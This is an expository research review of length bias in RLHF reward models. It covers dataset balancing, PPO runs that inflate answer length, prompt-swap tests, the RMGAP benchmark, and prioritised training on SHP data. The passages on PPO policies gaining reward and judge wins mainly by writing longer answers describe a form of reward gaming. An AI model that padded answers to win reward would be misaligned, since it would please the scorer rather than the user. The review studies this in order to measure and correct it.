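Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the imbalance by dropping pairs until the length differences in each dataset were symmetric, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if pairs whose chosen answer was 20 tokens longer outnumbered pairs whose chosen answer was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded the surplus. The chosen answer is then the longer one in half of the pairs and the mean length difference is about zero, so neither can bias the reward toward longer answers. They also tried random pairing, which adds pairs that compare an answer to the prompt with an answer to a different prompt.

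| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy, correlation | Stack: accuracy, correlation | RLCD: accuracy, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced lengths | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT, but the resulting reward model was barely more accurate than chance. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because the test set kept its original skew. The length rule scores 5.7 points above chance there, and a model that ignores length loses that advantage. The balanced model lost 8.9 points. Balancing also discarded at least 11% of the pairs on WebGPT and 26% on RLCD. RLCD lost less accuracy despite losing more data, so the smaller dataset is unlikely to be the main reason for the loss on WebGPT.

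Accuracy on WebGPT also fell less when another team balanced the dataset in the same way. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama 2, on the balanced data. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%, and the correlation from 0.51 to −0.11. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points with Llama-3-8B and by 5.7 with Vicuna-13B. A drop of several points therefore looks typical, and the near-chance result may be partly due to the particular model or training run.

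Bu and colleagues also counted errors separately by whether annotators had chosen the shorter or the longer answer. Before balancing, their Vicuna-7B model was wrong on 64% of the pairs in which annotators chose the shorter answer and 19% of those in which they chose the longer one. After balancing, the error rates were 37% and 44%, so a strong preference for longer answers had become a mild preference for shorter ones.

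On RLCD the reward model kept a correlation of 0.62 even though its training data were balanced. The rough formula gives zero for balanced data, so the correlation probably comes from differences between the training pairs and the fresh samples on which Singhal and colleagues measured it. For instance, the reward model may have learned to reward specific detail. In the balanced training data, the more detailed answer isn't longer on average, but when one language model answers the same prompt eight times, its more detailed answers probably are longer. The reward would then rise with length even if the reward model gave length itself no weight. Singhal and colleagues did not test this explanation, and say only that the bias may be harder to eliminate on RLCD.

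Random pairing did better on accuracy, maintaining or slightly improving it on all three datasets, and cut the correlation by a third to a half. The method does not explicitly use length. A later section covers a more developed version.

### What reinforcement learning did with these rewards

Singhal and colleagues then used the original reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and penalized the policies for drifting from the starting model. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

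The reward rose too. Sorting the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide, then comparing the average reward within each bucket, shows how much of the increase came from length. Greater length can explain little or none of an increase within a bucket. These increases made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure is probably higher because the answers were already close to the 256-token limit and could not grow much.

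The 2% figure is fragile because few WebGPT answers were as short after training as before, so most length buckets contain answers mainly from before or mainly from after training. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the drift penalty, the answers grew only to 120 tokens, the two sets overlapped more in length, and the share was 15%. In both runs, most of the extra reward on WebGPT came from longer answers.

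They then asked whether PPO needed a learned reward model at all. In its place they put a formula that looks only at the number of tokens $n(y)$ and gives the highest reward at a target length $L$:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{n(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, they took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model's ordinary answers, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

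| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without the drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one in every comparison. Each used 500 prompts, which gives a win rate a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

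The judge was a set of OpenAI models prompted to imitate human annotators, and it may also favor longer answers. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced these simulated annotators, reports that they chose the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people. A policy could therefore win more than half of its comparisons partly by writing longer answers.

The judge's preference for longer answers cannot explain all the results in the table, though. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the policy trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty explains the difference. Repetitive padding would take the policy far from the starting model, so the policy has to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. Consistent with this, answers on WebGPT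 and RLCD were longer and won less often without the penalty. The length-only reward may therefore have improved the answers a little. The learned reward models, trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, had no measurable advantage over it.

Several changes to the reinforcement learning step, including the stronger drift penalty and the removal of very long answers from training, shortened the WebGPT answers to between 120 and 128 tokens, but none brought them back to 100. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model is the main source of the problem.

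Repairing the reward models had uneven effects on the policies. On Stack, the balanced reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and the judge preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. That result is hard to attribute to a bias toward long answers in the judge. On RLCD, the policies trained with balancing and with random pairing each won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one. Random pairing even lengthened the RLCD answers from 94 to 112 tokens, although the reward model's correlation with length had fallen from 0.67 to 0.43. A lower correlation on samples from the starting model evidently does not guarantee shorter answers once the policy has moved away from that model.

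### The helpful-and-harmless data

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found the same bias in reward models trained on a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people chose the more helpful or the more harmless of two replies. Across 4,000 answers, reward rose with length, with a correlation of 0.18 to 0.39 depending on the base model. The paper calculated these correlations across the whole evaluation set rather than within each prompt, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.55 to 0.72 above.

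The harmless half of the data may lower the correlation. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons alone, its correlation with length was about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the answers. A short refusal is often the most harmless reply. Since the loss was the same and the training procedure similar, the reversal suggests that the bias comes from the comparisons.

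To repair the reward model, Shen and colleagues trained it together with a much smaller one. They added noise to the small model's input to obscure the meaning of the text, so that it would learn mainly from length and leave the rest to the large model. After training, they used only the large model as the reward. The correlation fell modestly for all three base models, for example from 0.39 to 0.30. With Alpaca, one of the three, ordinary PPO increased the average length from 513 to 689, while PPO with the repaired reward model increased it to 586. In human evaluation, the resulting policy had a 57% win rate against ordinary PPO, with ties counted as half a win.

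Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that strong reward models of 2026 still show a positive correlation between answer length and reward across pooled answers to many prompts, but that the correlation is close to zero among answers to the same prompt.

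## Swapping the prompt to see whether the reward changes

In a prompt swap, the researcher takes the two answers from a preference pair, has the reward model score them as answers to a different prompt, and compares the new reward gap with the old one. The part of the gap that depends only on the answers stays the same. The swap therefore tests at once for all features of the answers that don't depend on the prompt, while a correlation with length tests for only one of them.

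### The test on QRM-Llama3-8B

Mao and colleagues ran this test on QRM-Llama3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reward model. They replaced each pair's prompt with randomly sampled ones and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the new reward gaps next to the original gap. The new gaps "still center around their original values", which they take as a sign that the answers dominate the reward gap. They describe the data only as two datasets used for training, and they do not state how many prompts they tried per pair or report the spread numerically.

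The spread of the gaps matters because a swapped prompt can change which answer scores higher even if the mean gap stays the same. Suppose the original gap is 2 and the swapped gaps follow a normal distribution with mean 2. A random prompt then reverses the order of the two answers about 2% of the time if the standard deviation is 1, and about 16% of the time if it is 2.

The swap test can't show that the Bradley-Terry loss caused the insensitivity, because QRM-Llama3-8B was trained differently. As Dorka (2024) describes in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, the QRM models estimate a distribution of scores for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a further network weights these distributions to produce the final reward. The insensitivity may instead reflect a wider problem, since a model trained on ratings can also neglect the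 prompt if each answer appears under only one prompt. QRM-Llama3-8B is also just one model, and Dorka has since replaced it with a version trained on cleaner data.

### Scores that fall together

A wrong prompt can greatly change the scores of two answers without changing the gap between them. If the answers score 5 and 3 under their own prompt and 1 and −1 under an unrelated one, both have lost four points and the gap is still 2. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, rescored answers under wrong prompts and found that the scores of Skywork reward models fell, so these models evidently detect that an answer doesn't fit its prompt. But the two answers in a preference pair usually fit the original prompt about equally well and a random prompt about equally badly, so most of the drop cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

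The part of the score that cancels can still contain useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled answers to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores, as a developer might when filtering training data. They then repeated the selection after subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score, which doesn't change the reward gap between answers to the same prompt. The average helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The two largest drops were for Skywork models trained on preference pairs, even though shifting both scores in a pair equally doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss.

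A test of whether a reward model uses the prompt can give different results for individual scores and for the gap between two responses' scores. Mao and colleagues divide this gap into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part.

### A rule for splitting the gap

On their conference poster, Mao and colleagues put the two parts as questions. The prompt-free gap describes which answer the reward model prefers if the prompt is unknown, and the prompt-related gap describes what knowing the prompt adds. In symbols, for two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$,

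$$\Delta(x, y_1, y_2) = \Delta_{\text{rel}}(x, y_1, y_2) + \Delta_{\text{free}}(y_1, y_2).$$

Mao and colleagues reject averaging each answer's reward over many prompts as a way to find the prompt-free part, because one extreme reward can dominate the average. In their example, the first answer scores a million and the second scores 0 under one prompt in a thousand. Under all the others, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. The average rewards are 1,000 and about 1, even though the second answer scores higher under 99.9% of prompts.

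When reward gaps are averaged, a single enormous gap can outweigh all the others. Working with probabilities solves this, because the sigmoid keeps every prompt's contribution between 0 and 1. The paper instead attributes the problem to the arbitrary scale of rewards, since each prompt can add its own constant to both scores. But those constants cancel when the gaps are averaged over the same prompts, and the average gap in the example is still 999 in favor of the first answer.

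Mao and colleagues therefore treat each gap as a random verdict, in which the first answer wins with probability $\sigma(\text{gap})$. The total gap, the prompt-free gap and the prompt-related gap each produce a verdict of this kind. They also define an averaged verdict, which uses the total gap's winning probability averaged over the prompts that could have led to these two answers. Their conditions involve mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another and is zero if the two are independent. In plain words, the conditions are:

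- The prompt-free verdict must reveal as much about the averaged verdict as about the verdict for the actual prompt. This holds automatically if the prompt-free part depends only on the answers.
- The prompt-related verdict must reveal nothing about the averaged verdict.
- Subject to these constraints, the prompt-related verdict should be as uncertain as possible, which means that it favors each answer half the time.

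They prove that a simple rule satisfies all of this. For every pair of answers, the prompt-related part must favor neither answer on average over the plausible prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta(x, y_1, y_2) - \Delta_{\text{free}}(y_1, y_2)\big)\big] = \tfrac12.$$

The conditions apply to the dataset as a whole, so other splits could also meet them. This rule's advantage is that it works for one pair at a time.

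The left side of the equation falls steadily as $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ rises, so only one value gives one half, and a binary search can find it. If rewards range from −10 to 10, the gap lies between −20 and 20. The search first tries the midpoint, 0. If the average probability is above one half, 0 is too low and the search continues between 0 and 20. Otherwise it continues between −20 and 0. Twelve such steps narrow the range to less than 0.01. Every step reuses the same scores, so the reward model needs to score the two answers only once under each prompt. The method requires no second model.

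With two equally likely prompts, the prompt-free gap is simply the midpoint of the two gaps:

| Gap under prompt A | Gap under prompt B | Prompt-free gap | Prompt-related gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +3 | 3 | 0 and 0 |
| +3 | +1 | 2 | +1 and −1 |
| +3 | −3 | 0 | +3 and −3 |

In the second row, subtracting 2 leaves gaps of +1 and −1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Their average is one half, as the rule requires. Before the subtraction, the first answer wins under both prompts, and the prompt changes only the margin. In the last row, the winner depends on the prompt, and the answers alone give no reason to prefer either.

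The rule differs from a plain average when there are more prompts or the weights are unequal. In the example with the reward of a million, it gives a prompt-free gap of about −1, which favors the second answer. Large gaps still have some influence. With three equally likely prompts and gaps of −1, −1 and +10, the average gap is 2.67 and the prompt-free gap is 0.10, which slightly favors the first answer even though the second has the higher reward under two of the three prompts.

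### Which prompts count as plausible

The average in the rule should give more weight to prompts that are more likely to have produced the two answers. A prompt about French geography is a plausible source for two descriptions of Paris, while a request to fix a computer program is not. By Bayes' rule, the weight is

$$P(x \mid y_1, y_2) \propto P(x)\,P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x).$$

If the answers were written by a language model whose token probabilities are available, Mao and colleagues can calculate the last two factors by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive token. As a shortcut for other data, they sample $K$ prompts, always including the original, give the original a fixed weight $p$, and divide the remaining $1-p$ equally among the others.

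The exact calculation will often put nearly all the weight on the original prompt, because small differences multiply over a long text. If every token is 5% less likely under another prompt, a pair of 200-token answers is about 800 million times less likely under that prompt.

If only one prompt is plausible, the probability under that prompt must be one half after the subtraction, so the prompt-free gap must equal the entire gap and the prompt-related gap must be zero. For example, a reward model might correctly favor the single word "Paris" over the earlier 400-word description of the city because the prompt asks for the capital of France. If that is the only plausible prompt, the method still assigns the whole preference to the prompt-free part. Mao and colleagues call this a pessimistic estimate. Without a second prompt, they can't confirm that the preference depends on the first, so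 they assume that it doesn't.

The shortcut avoids this extreme, but its result depends on the choice of $p$. Suppose the gap is +3 under the original prompt and −3 under the only alternative. The prompt-free gap is then 0 with $p = 0.5$ and 2.78 with $p = 0.9$, even though the reward model behaves the same way in both cases. A prompt-free gap of 2.78 could therefore come from a reward model that ignores the prompt or from one that completely reverses its preference when the prompt changes.

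### Good reasons for a gap to survive

Even a reliably measured prompt-free gap may not reflect a spurious preference. Many factual errors, like garbled text, deserve a low score under almost any prompt. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is better than "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and a reward model can rank them correctly without the question because the answers restate it. A false step in a mathematical solution or a bug that crashes a program can often be detected without the prompt too. If most pairs in a dataset differ in these ways, a good reward model would have large prompt-free gaps.

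Another problem with random prompts is that neither answer may suit them. If the prompt asks for a bread recipe, both sentences about Australia are useless. One could argue that the reward gap between them should shrink to zero, or that the true sentence should still score higher. Nobody has labelled the correct winner in these cases, so the swap test measures how much the gap changes but not whether the reward model is right.

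Mao and colleagues warn of "catastrophic results" when a reward model like this is given new combinations of prompts and answers. Such results would follow when the new prompt should reverse the order of the answers, as with the two questions about Paris, but randomly chosen prompts will seldom do this. Random prompts also produce combinations unlike the matched prompts and answers on which developers train reward models, so the scores may be partly arbitrary. Mao and colleagues accept this concern for policies trained with DPO. They exclude the implicit rewards of these policies from the method because the values can become very unstable under mismatched prompts.

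Their method assumes that the reward is the sum of the two parts, and they caution that the estimated parts will be inaccurate if the true relationship has another form. For this reason, they do not use the prompt-related part as a reward on its own. They use only the prompt-free part, to decide which pairs to train on. The next section covers the results.

To test what happens when the assumption fails, Mao and colleagues built an artificial reward that multiplies the answer's length, divided by the average length, by 1.0 if the answer is the better one for the prompt and by 0.1 if it is the worse one. If one answer is twice the average length and the other is average, the longer answer leads by 1.9 when it is better and trails by 0.8 when it is worse. With equal weights, the additive method gives a prompt-free gap of 0.55 in favor of the longer answer. This is the correct direction of the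 length bias, but no fixed bonus can describe a reward in which length matters ten times as much for a good answer as for a bad one. When they applied the method to this reward, with added noise and answers from a public dataset, most, but not all, of the pairs with a shorter chosen answer received the relatively low prompt-free gaps they should have.

### Prompts written to change the right answer

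A more conclusive test scores the same answers under several prompts, with a known winner for each prompt. About half of RewardBench's Chat Hard section comes close, because its rejected answers respond to a similar but different prompt. However, it never scores the same pair under that other prompt, where the rejected answer should win. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that includes such reversals.

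Each of its 1,097 tasks starts with a prompt from an existing collection in one of four domains: chat, writing, reasoning or safety. Language models write four answers in clearly different styles, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then sees all four answers and writes a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer is the most suitable. The new prompts are not supposed to name the style directly. In one task about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer suits a user who needs a precise definition for legal documents, while a long, casual answer suits a user who has to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop. Zhou and Li add two paraphrases of each new prompt, making twelve prompts per task.

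Two language models reviewed the answers and prompts, and a third settled disagreements. Zhou and Li also checked the mathematical answers and ran the code, so that the answers to a reasoning task would differ in style but not correctness. Finally, they inspected a random 20% of the data by hand.

In this design, for every two answers, there is a prompt under which the first should win and another under which the second should win. A reward that ignores the prompt favors the same answer both times, so it is right exactly half the time, whether it depends on length, fluency or anything else. When it has to pick the best of all four answers, it is right 25% of the time. A rule based on length does no better, even though the answers written to be verbose average 1,117 tokens and the terse ones 528.

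Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and scoring methods. The table shows a selection, with averages over the four domains.

| Model | How it scores answers | Correct between two answers | Correct among four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prompt-free reward | Ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward | 68.0% | 46.6% |
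| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Scalar reward | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Scalar reward | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar reward | 50.0% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | Ranks all four in one reply | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit reward of a DPO policy | 55.4% | 31.1% |

The best current reward models score well above the prompt-free level, so they do use the prompt, but far from reliably. If the first Skywork model never ranks a pair of answers wrongly under both of their prompts, its 70% accuracy means that it ranks 40% of pairs correctly under both prompts and gives the same answer the higher reward each time in the other 60%. If it sometimes ranks a pair wrongly under both prompts, the share of pairs in which the same answer wins each time is below 60%.

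This figure relates directly to the decomposition because, with two equally likely prompts, the same answer wins under both exactly when the prompt-free gap is larger in magnitude than the prompt-related gap. RMGAP chooses prompts that should reverse the order, so a prompt-free gap that large is an error here, but in the random swap test it could reflect a sound judgment of quality.

The scores are little evidence that only the Bradley-Terry loss leads to this weakness. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B among the models trained on ratings of individual answers, and its accuracy is within a point of that of the Skywork model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The two models were trained on different data as well as with different losses, so the comparison is only suggestive.

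Zhou and Li also measured how often a model ranks the four answers identically under all three phrasings of a prompt. The best Skywork model did so 58% of the time and Qwen3-235B only 16%. High consistency is not necessarily a good sign, because a reward that ignored the prompt would score 100%. The two DPO policies had accuracies of about 55% but consistencies of 56% and 59%, similar to the best Skywork model.

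Accuracy varied by domain. The first Skywork model reached 73% on chat and safety, 68% on writing and 66% on reasoning. Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical derivations and code explanations vary less in style, which would make the right answer harder to identify.

Language models wrote all the answers and the new prompts, and largely decided which answer suits which prompt, so some labels may be debatable. There is no figure for human accuracy, so it is unclear how close to 100% a good reward model should score. The general-purpose models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models available now might do better.

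RMGAP tests whether a reward model responds to fairly subtle differences between prompts, since all four answers address the same subject and differ mainly in how they do it. A reward model could do badly on this test and still reject an answer to the wrong question. These subtle differences are the relevant ones for length bias, because a request for a brief definition and a request for a full explanation may differ in little besides the length they call for. Zhou and Li show that prompt-free preferences are common, but they do not report whether the answers that win under the wrong prompt tend to be longer, so we cannot tell how many of these preferences concern length.

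## Training on data in which 80% of the chosen answers are longer

Public preference datasets differ in subject, labelling and size as well as in length imbalance, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the imbalance. Mao and colleagues set the imbalance themselves. They started from the *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, which contains 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. Each pair is two replies to the same post, and users' votes determine the chosen one. The dataset also uses timing, because a later comment with the higher score had less time to collect votes.

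Mao and colleagues kept every pair from SHP in which the chosen reply was longer and added a quarter as many in which it was not, so the chosen reply is longer in 80% of the resulting pairs. Leaving out the rest made the skewed dataset smaller than SHP. If the chosen reply is longer in 60% of SHP's pairs, for example, the skewed dataset has three quarters as many pairs as SHP. They used the skewed dataset to train a reward model from the one-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

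### How the gaps moved during training

At four evenly spaced points in training, Mao and colleagues plotted a sample of pairs by their prompt-free and prompt-related gaps, which they calculated by rescoring the answers under other prompts. Under ordinary training, the prompt-related gaps grew gradually. The prompt-free gaps grew much faster in pairs whose chosen answer was longer and fell in pairs whose chosen answer was shorter. A growing bonus for length has this effect because it favors the chosen answer in the first group and the rejected answer in the second.

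The fall is stronger evidence than the growth. A model that learned to read the prompt could also show growing prompt-free gaps, because the method can classify almost the whole reward gap as prompt-free if the original prompt gets most of the weight. Mao and colleagues do not report the weight they used. But such a model would not increasingly favor the rejected answer whenever that answer is longer. The preference could still be for something that accompanies length, such as detail.

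### Postponing pairs with a large prompt-free gap

The remedy changes which pairs the model trains on, but not the loss. An update with the Bradley-Terry loss widens the total reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers, but nothing determines whether the prompt-free or the prompt-dependent part of the gap grows. Mao and colleagues argue that growth in either part is good if the prompt-free gap is small or negative, because the model then learns more about the prompt or loses a bias against the chosen answer. If the prompt-free gap is large, the loss may already be nearly flat, so training on the pair changes the model little. If the loss is not yet flat, the update is likely to strengthen a preference unrelated to the prompt.

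Prioritised training therefore repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random pair and calculate its prompt-free gap under the current reward model.
2. If the gap is below a threshold, add the pair to the next batch. If not, put it back into the dataset.
3. Once the batch is full, update the model on it with the ordinary loss.
4. Sort all the gaps calculated since the last update, including those of the pairs put back, into two clusters, and move the threshold towards the boundary between them.

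With $\lambda_t$ as the current threshold and $\hat\lambda_t$ as the boundary, the last step is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \alpha\,\lambda_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\lambda_t.$$

The threshold starts at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.8 or 0.9. If the gaps are −1.2, −0.8, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6, k-means, a standard clustering method, separates the two negative values from the three positive ones and puts the boundary halfway between the two cluster averages, at 0.13. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the threshold moves a tenth of the way to that boundary, to 0.013. It has to move because the scale of the gaps changes considerably during training, and it moves slowly because the gaps in any one batch are noisy.

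A pair whose prompt-free gap stays large could return forever, so the number of returns is limited. The program can put the pair back immediately and reduce the number of returns it has left, or it can set the pair aside until the dataset runs out, then reload everything and check again, up to a fixed number of reloads. Either way, some pairs may never contribute to an update.

This procedure selects more pairs with shorter winners even though it doesn't measure length, and the word-counting model from earlier shows why. At the best length advantage for this dataset, 1.39, the prompt-free gap is +1.39 for every pair with a longer winner and −1.39 for every other pair. With the threshold between these values, the next batch contains only pairs with shorter winners, and training on them lowers the advantage. If the advantage drops below zero, the pairs with longer winners have the lower gap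 and enter the batch instead. The advantage ends up hovering around zero. In a real reward model, other features also affect the gaps, so the two groups overlap and the selection is less extreme.

The number of shorter winners limits how far prioritised training can balance the data. If every batch were half longer and half shorter winners, the shorter ones would run out after 40% of the dataset, with three quarters of the longer winners still unused. Prioritised training then resembles the length balancing that Singhal and colleagues tried, but it doesn't require knowing in advance that length is the problem. It does require extra computation, since the reward model must score each candidate pair under several prompts, including pairs that are then put back.

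### Results on RewardBench

The table gives the average accuracy over three seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds.

| Training on the skewed data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 ± 2.1 | 29.8 ± 0.7 | 36.4 ± 0.9 | 58.2 ± 1.1 | 50.6 ± 1.0 |
| Prioritised | 86.8 ± 1.8 | 31.1 ± 0.8 | 45.1 ± 0.8 | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 55.8 ± 1.1 |

The average gain of 5.2 points is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to random variation between seeds. Chat and Safety account for more than four fifths of the gain. The gains in Chat Hard and Reasoning are only about twice their standard errors, which is weak evidence with three runs each.

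The small gain in Chat Hard is the most disappointing result. The remedy is supposed to make the reward model's scores depend more on the prompt, and many Chat Hard pairs can't be judged correctly without it. Both models still scored the wrong answer higher about 70% of the time.

The length imbalance may not be the cause of the scores below 50%. Lambert and colleagues tested two SteamSHP models, which were trained on SHP data that nobody had altered to make 80% of the chosen answers longer. Unlike ordinary reward models, these models read both answers together and pick one. They were about 79% accurate on SHP test pairs but scored only 33% to 37% on Chat Hard, 28% to 29% on Safety and 36% to 38% on Reasoning.

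The low Safety score may have another cause. In 490 of the section's 740 pairs, the chosen answer is a refusal or another harmless reply to a request that a chatbot should not fulfil. In the other 250, the chosen answer helps with a harmless request. A model that always preferred the answer that complies would therefore score about 34%, close to the 36.4% from ordinary training on the skewed data. The SteamSHP models followed this pattern, scoring 88% to 89% on the harmless requests but only 2% to 8% on the pairs that test refusals of dangerous or offensive requests. Reddit users rarely vote for refusals, so training on SHP does little to teach a model to prefer them. A preference for long answers would also lower the rewards of short refusals, so the overall Safety score is not enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

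### Requests that reverse the label

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues changed the prompts instead of the share of pairs in which the longer reply was chosen. They copied half of the SHP pairs, swapped the chosen and rejected replies in the copies, and justified each swap by adding a length request to the prompt. If the longer reply was originally chosen, the new prompt ended with "Give a response that is as short as possible." Otherwise, it asked for the longest possible response.

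The same two answers now appear under two prompts, with a different answer winning under each, as in the earlier example of "Paris" and the 400-word description. Ordinary training on these data produced a reward model that did worse on RewardBench, even though such pairs could be expected to make its scores depend more on the prompt.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
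|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with reversed copies | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
| Prioritised, with reversed copies | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| Ordinary, original data only | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 |

The reversed copies cost ordinary training 5.6 points on average, and more than half of the loss came from Reasoning. Prioritised training recovered nearly all of it. (Its four section scores average 51.3, slightly below the 51.6 that Mao and colleagues report.)

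According to the paper, the reversed copies are easier to learn because their labels follow from length alone. The ordinary model therefore overfitted to them and developed a strong prompt-free preference for the originally rejected answers, while prioritised training selected more of the original pairs. However, a model cannot predict the reversed copies' labels from length alone, because the added request determines whether the longer or the shorter answer should win. A preference that depends on the request is prompt-related, although the method could still classify it as prompt-free. The drop in Reasoning suggests that the training also harmed performance on prompts without the added request.

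Prioritised training did not beat training on the original data, so a developer would have done as well by deleting the copies. Deleting them may still be undesirable, because a user who asks for the shortest possible answer should get a short one, and RewardBench does not test whether the reward models learned to respect these requests. The plots of the decomposed gaps are mildly encouraging, since prioritised training gave both the original and the reversed pairs positive prompt-related gaps.

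### Larger models and data without an imposed skew

Mao and colleagues also trained reward models from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 300,000 of the about 700,000 pairs in a public collection by RLHFlow, an open-source project, and on SHP without added skew. The table gives the results of ordinary and prioritised training in percent.

| Model and data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
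|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, RLHFlow | 93 → 96 | 50 → 59 | 67 → 81 | 78 → 89 | 72 → 82 |
| Mistral 7B, RLHFlow | 90 → 94 | 49 → 56 | 60 → 69 | 69 → 81 | 66 → 75 |
| Llama 8B, SHP | 91 → 95 | 39 → 46 | 46 → 61 | 75 → 88 | 63 → 72 |
| Mistral 7B, SHP | 84 → 90 | 33 → 39 | 45 → 52 | 59 → 74 | 55 → 64 |

The averages rose by 9 or 10 points in all four comparisons, while the standard deviation between seeds was 1 to 4 points. Chat Hard improved by 6 to 9 points, much more than with the one-billion-parameter model. RRM (described in a later section), which adds constructed pairs to the training data, raised the averages by a third to a half as much.

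The choice of settings cannot explain much of the improvement. Mao and colleagues tried two clustering methods and two values of $\alpha$ with the Llama model on SHP and kept the best combination. The four combinations averaged between 70% and 72%, compared with 63% for ordinary training.

A more serious problem is the weak baseline. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a reward model that also started from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and used the plain Bradley-Terry loss for a single pass over its data. The code repository, *RLHF Reward Modeling*, lists it as FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the model mentioned earlier for its uneven Chat and Chat Hard scores. Its average over the four sections is 84.7%, almost 13 points above Mao and colleagues' ordinary training and nearly 3 points above their remedy. Ordinary training can therefore do far better than 72% with this base model, and the remedy might add less to a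 stronger baseline. The comparison does not show that the remedy is useless, because the two teams may have used different mixtures and amounts of data.

### Effects on the policy

To test the effect on a policy, Mao and colleagues used the Llama reward models trained on SHP without added skew to improve LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, either by best-of-N sampling or by DPO. For DPO, the policy generated several answers to each prompt from a public collection, and the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new preference pair. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, first with the length correction, then without.

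| Method | Ordinary reward model | Prioritised reward model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.5%, 38.8% | 40.6%, 42.3% |
| Best of 4 | 33.2%, 42.5% | 38.5%, 45.0% |
| Best of 32 | 35.8%, 45.1% | 44.7%, 48.3% |

The difference between the two win rates roughly measures how much the policy gains from the judge's preference for long answers. Prioritised training reduced it from 8.3 to 1.7 points with DPO, from 9.3 to 3.6 with the best of 32 answers, and from 9.3 to 6.5 with the best of 4. The individual win rates varied by 1 to 2 points between seeds, so the reduction for the best of 4 is the least certain.

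These results are the most direct evidence that the remedy weakens length bias on data that nobody deliberately skewed. The raw win rates also rose. RRM reduced the difference about as much with DPO, to 1.4 points, but its length-controlled win rates were 1 to 4 points lower than those of prioritised training. Mao and colleagues report neither the average answer lengths nor the starting policy's win rate, so readers cannot tell whether the ordinary reward model made answers longer or how much either reward model improved the policy.

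The DPO policies were also tested on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The score rose from 7.83 to 8.44 for the first turn and from 6.51 to 8.03 for the second.

### How much harm the imbalance did

Measuring how much the length imbalance hurt performance in the 80/20 experiment would require ordinary training on an equally large sample of SHP with as many shorter as longer winners. Neither the paper nor its appendices include such a control, so the improvement from 50.6% to 55.8% should not be read as that measurement.

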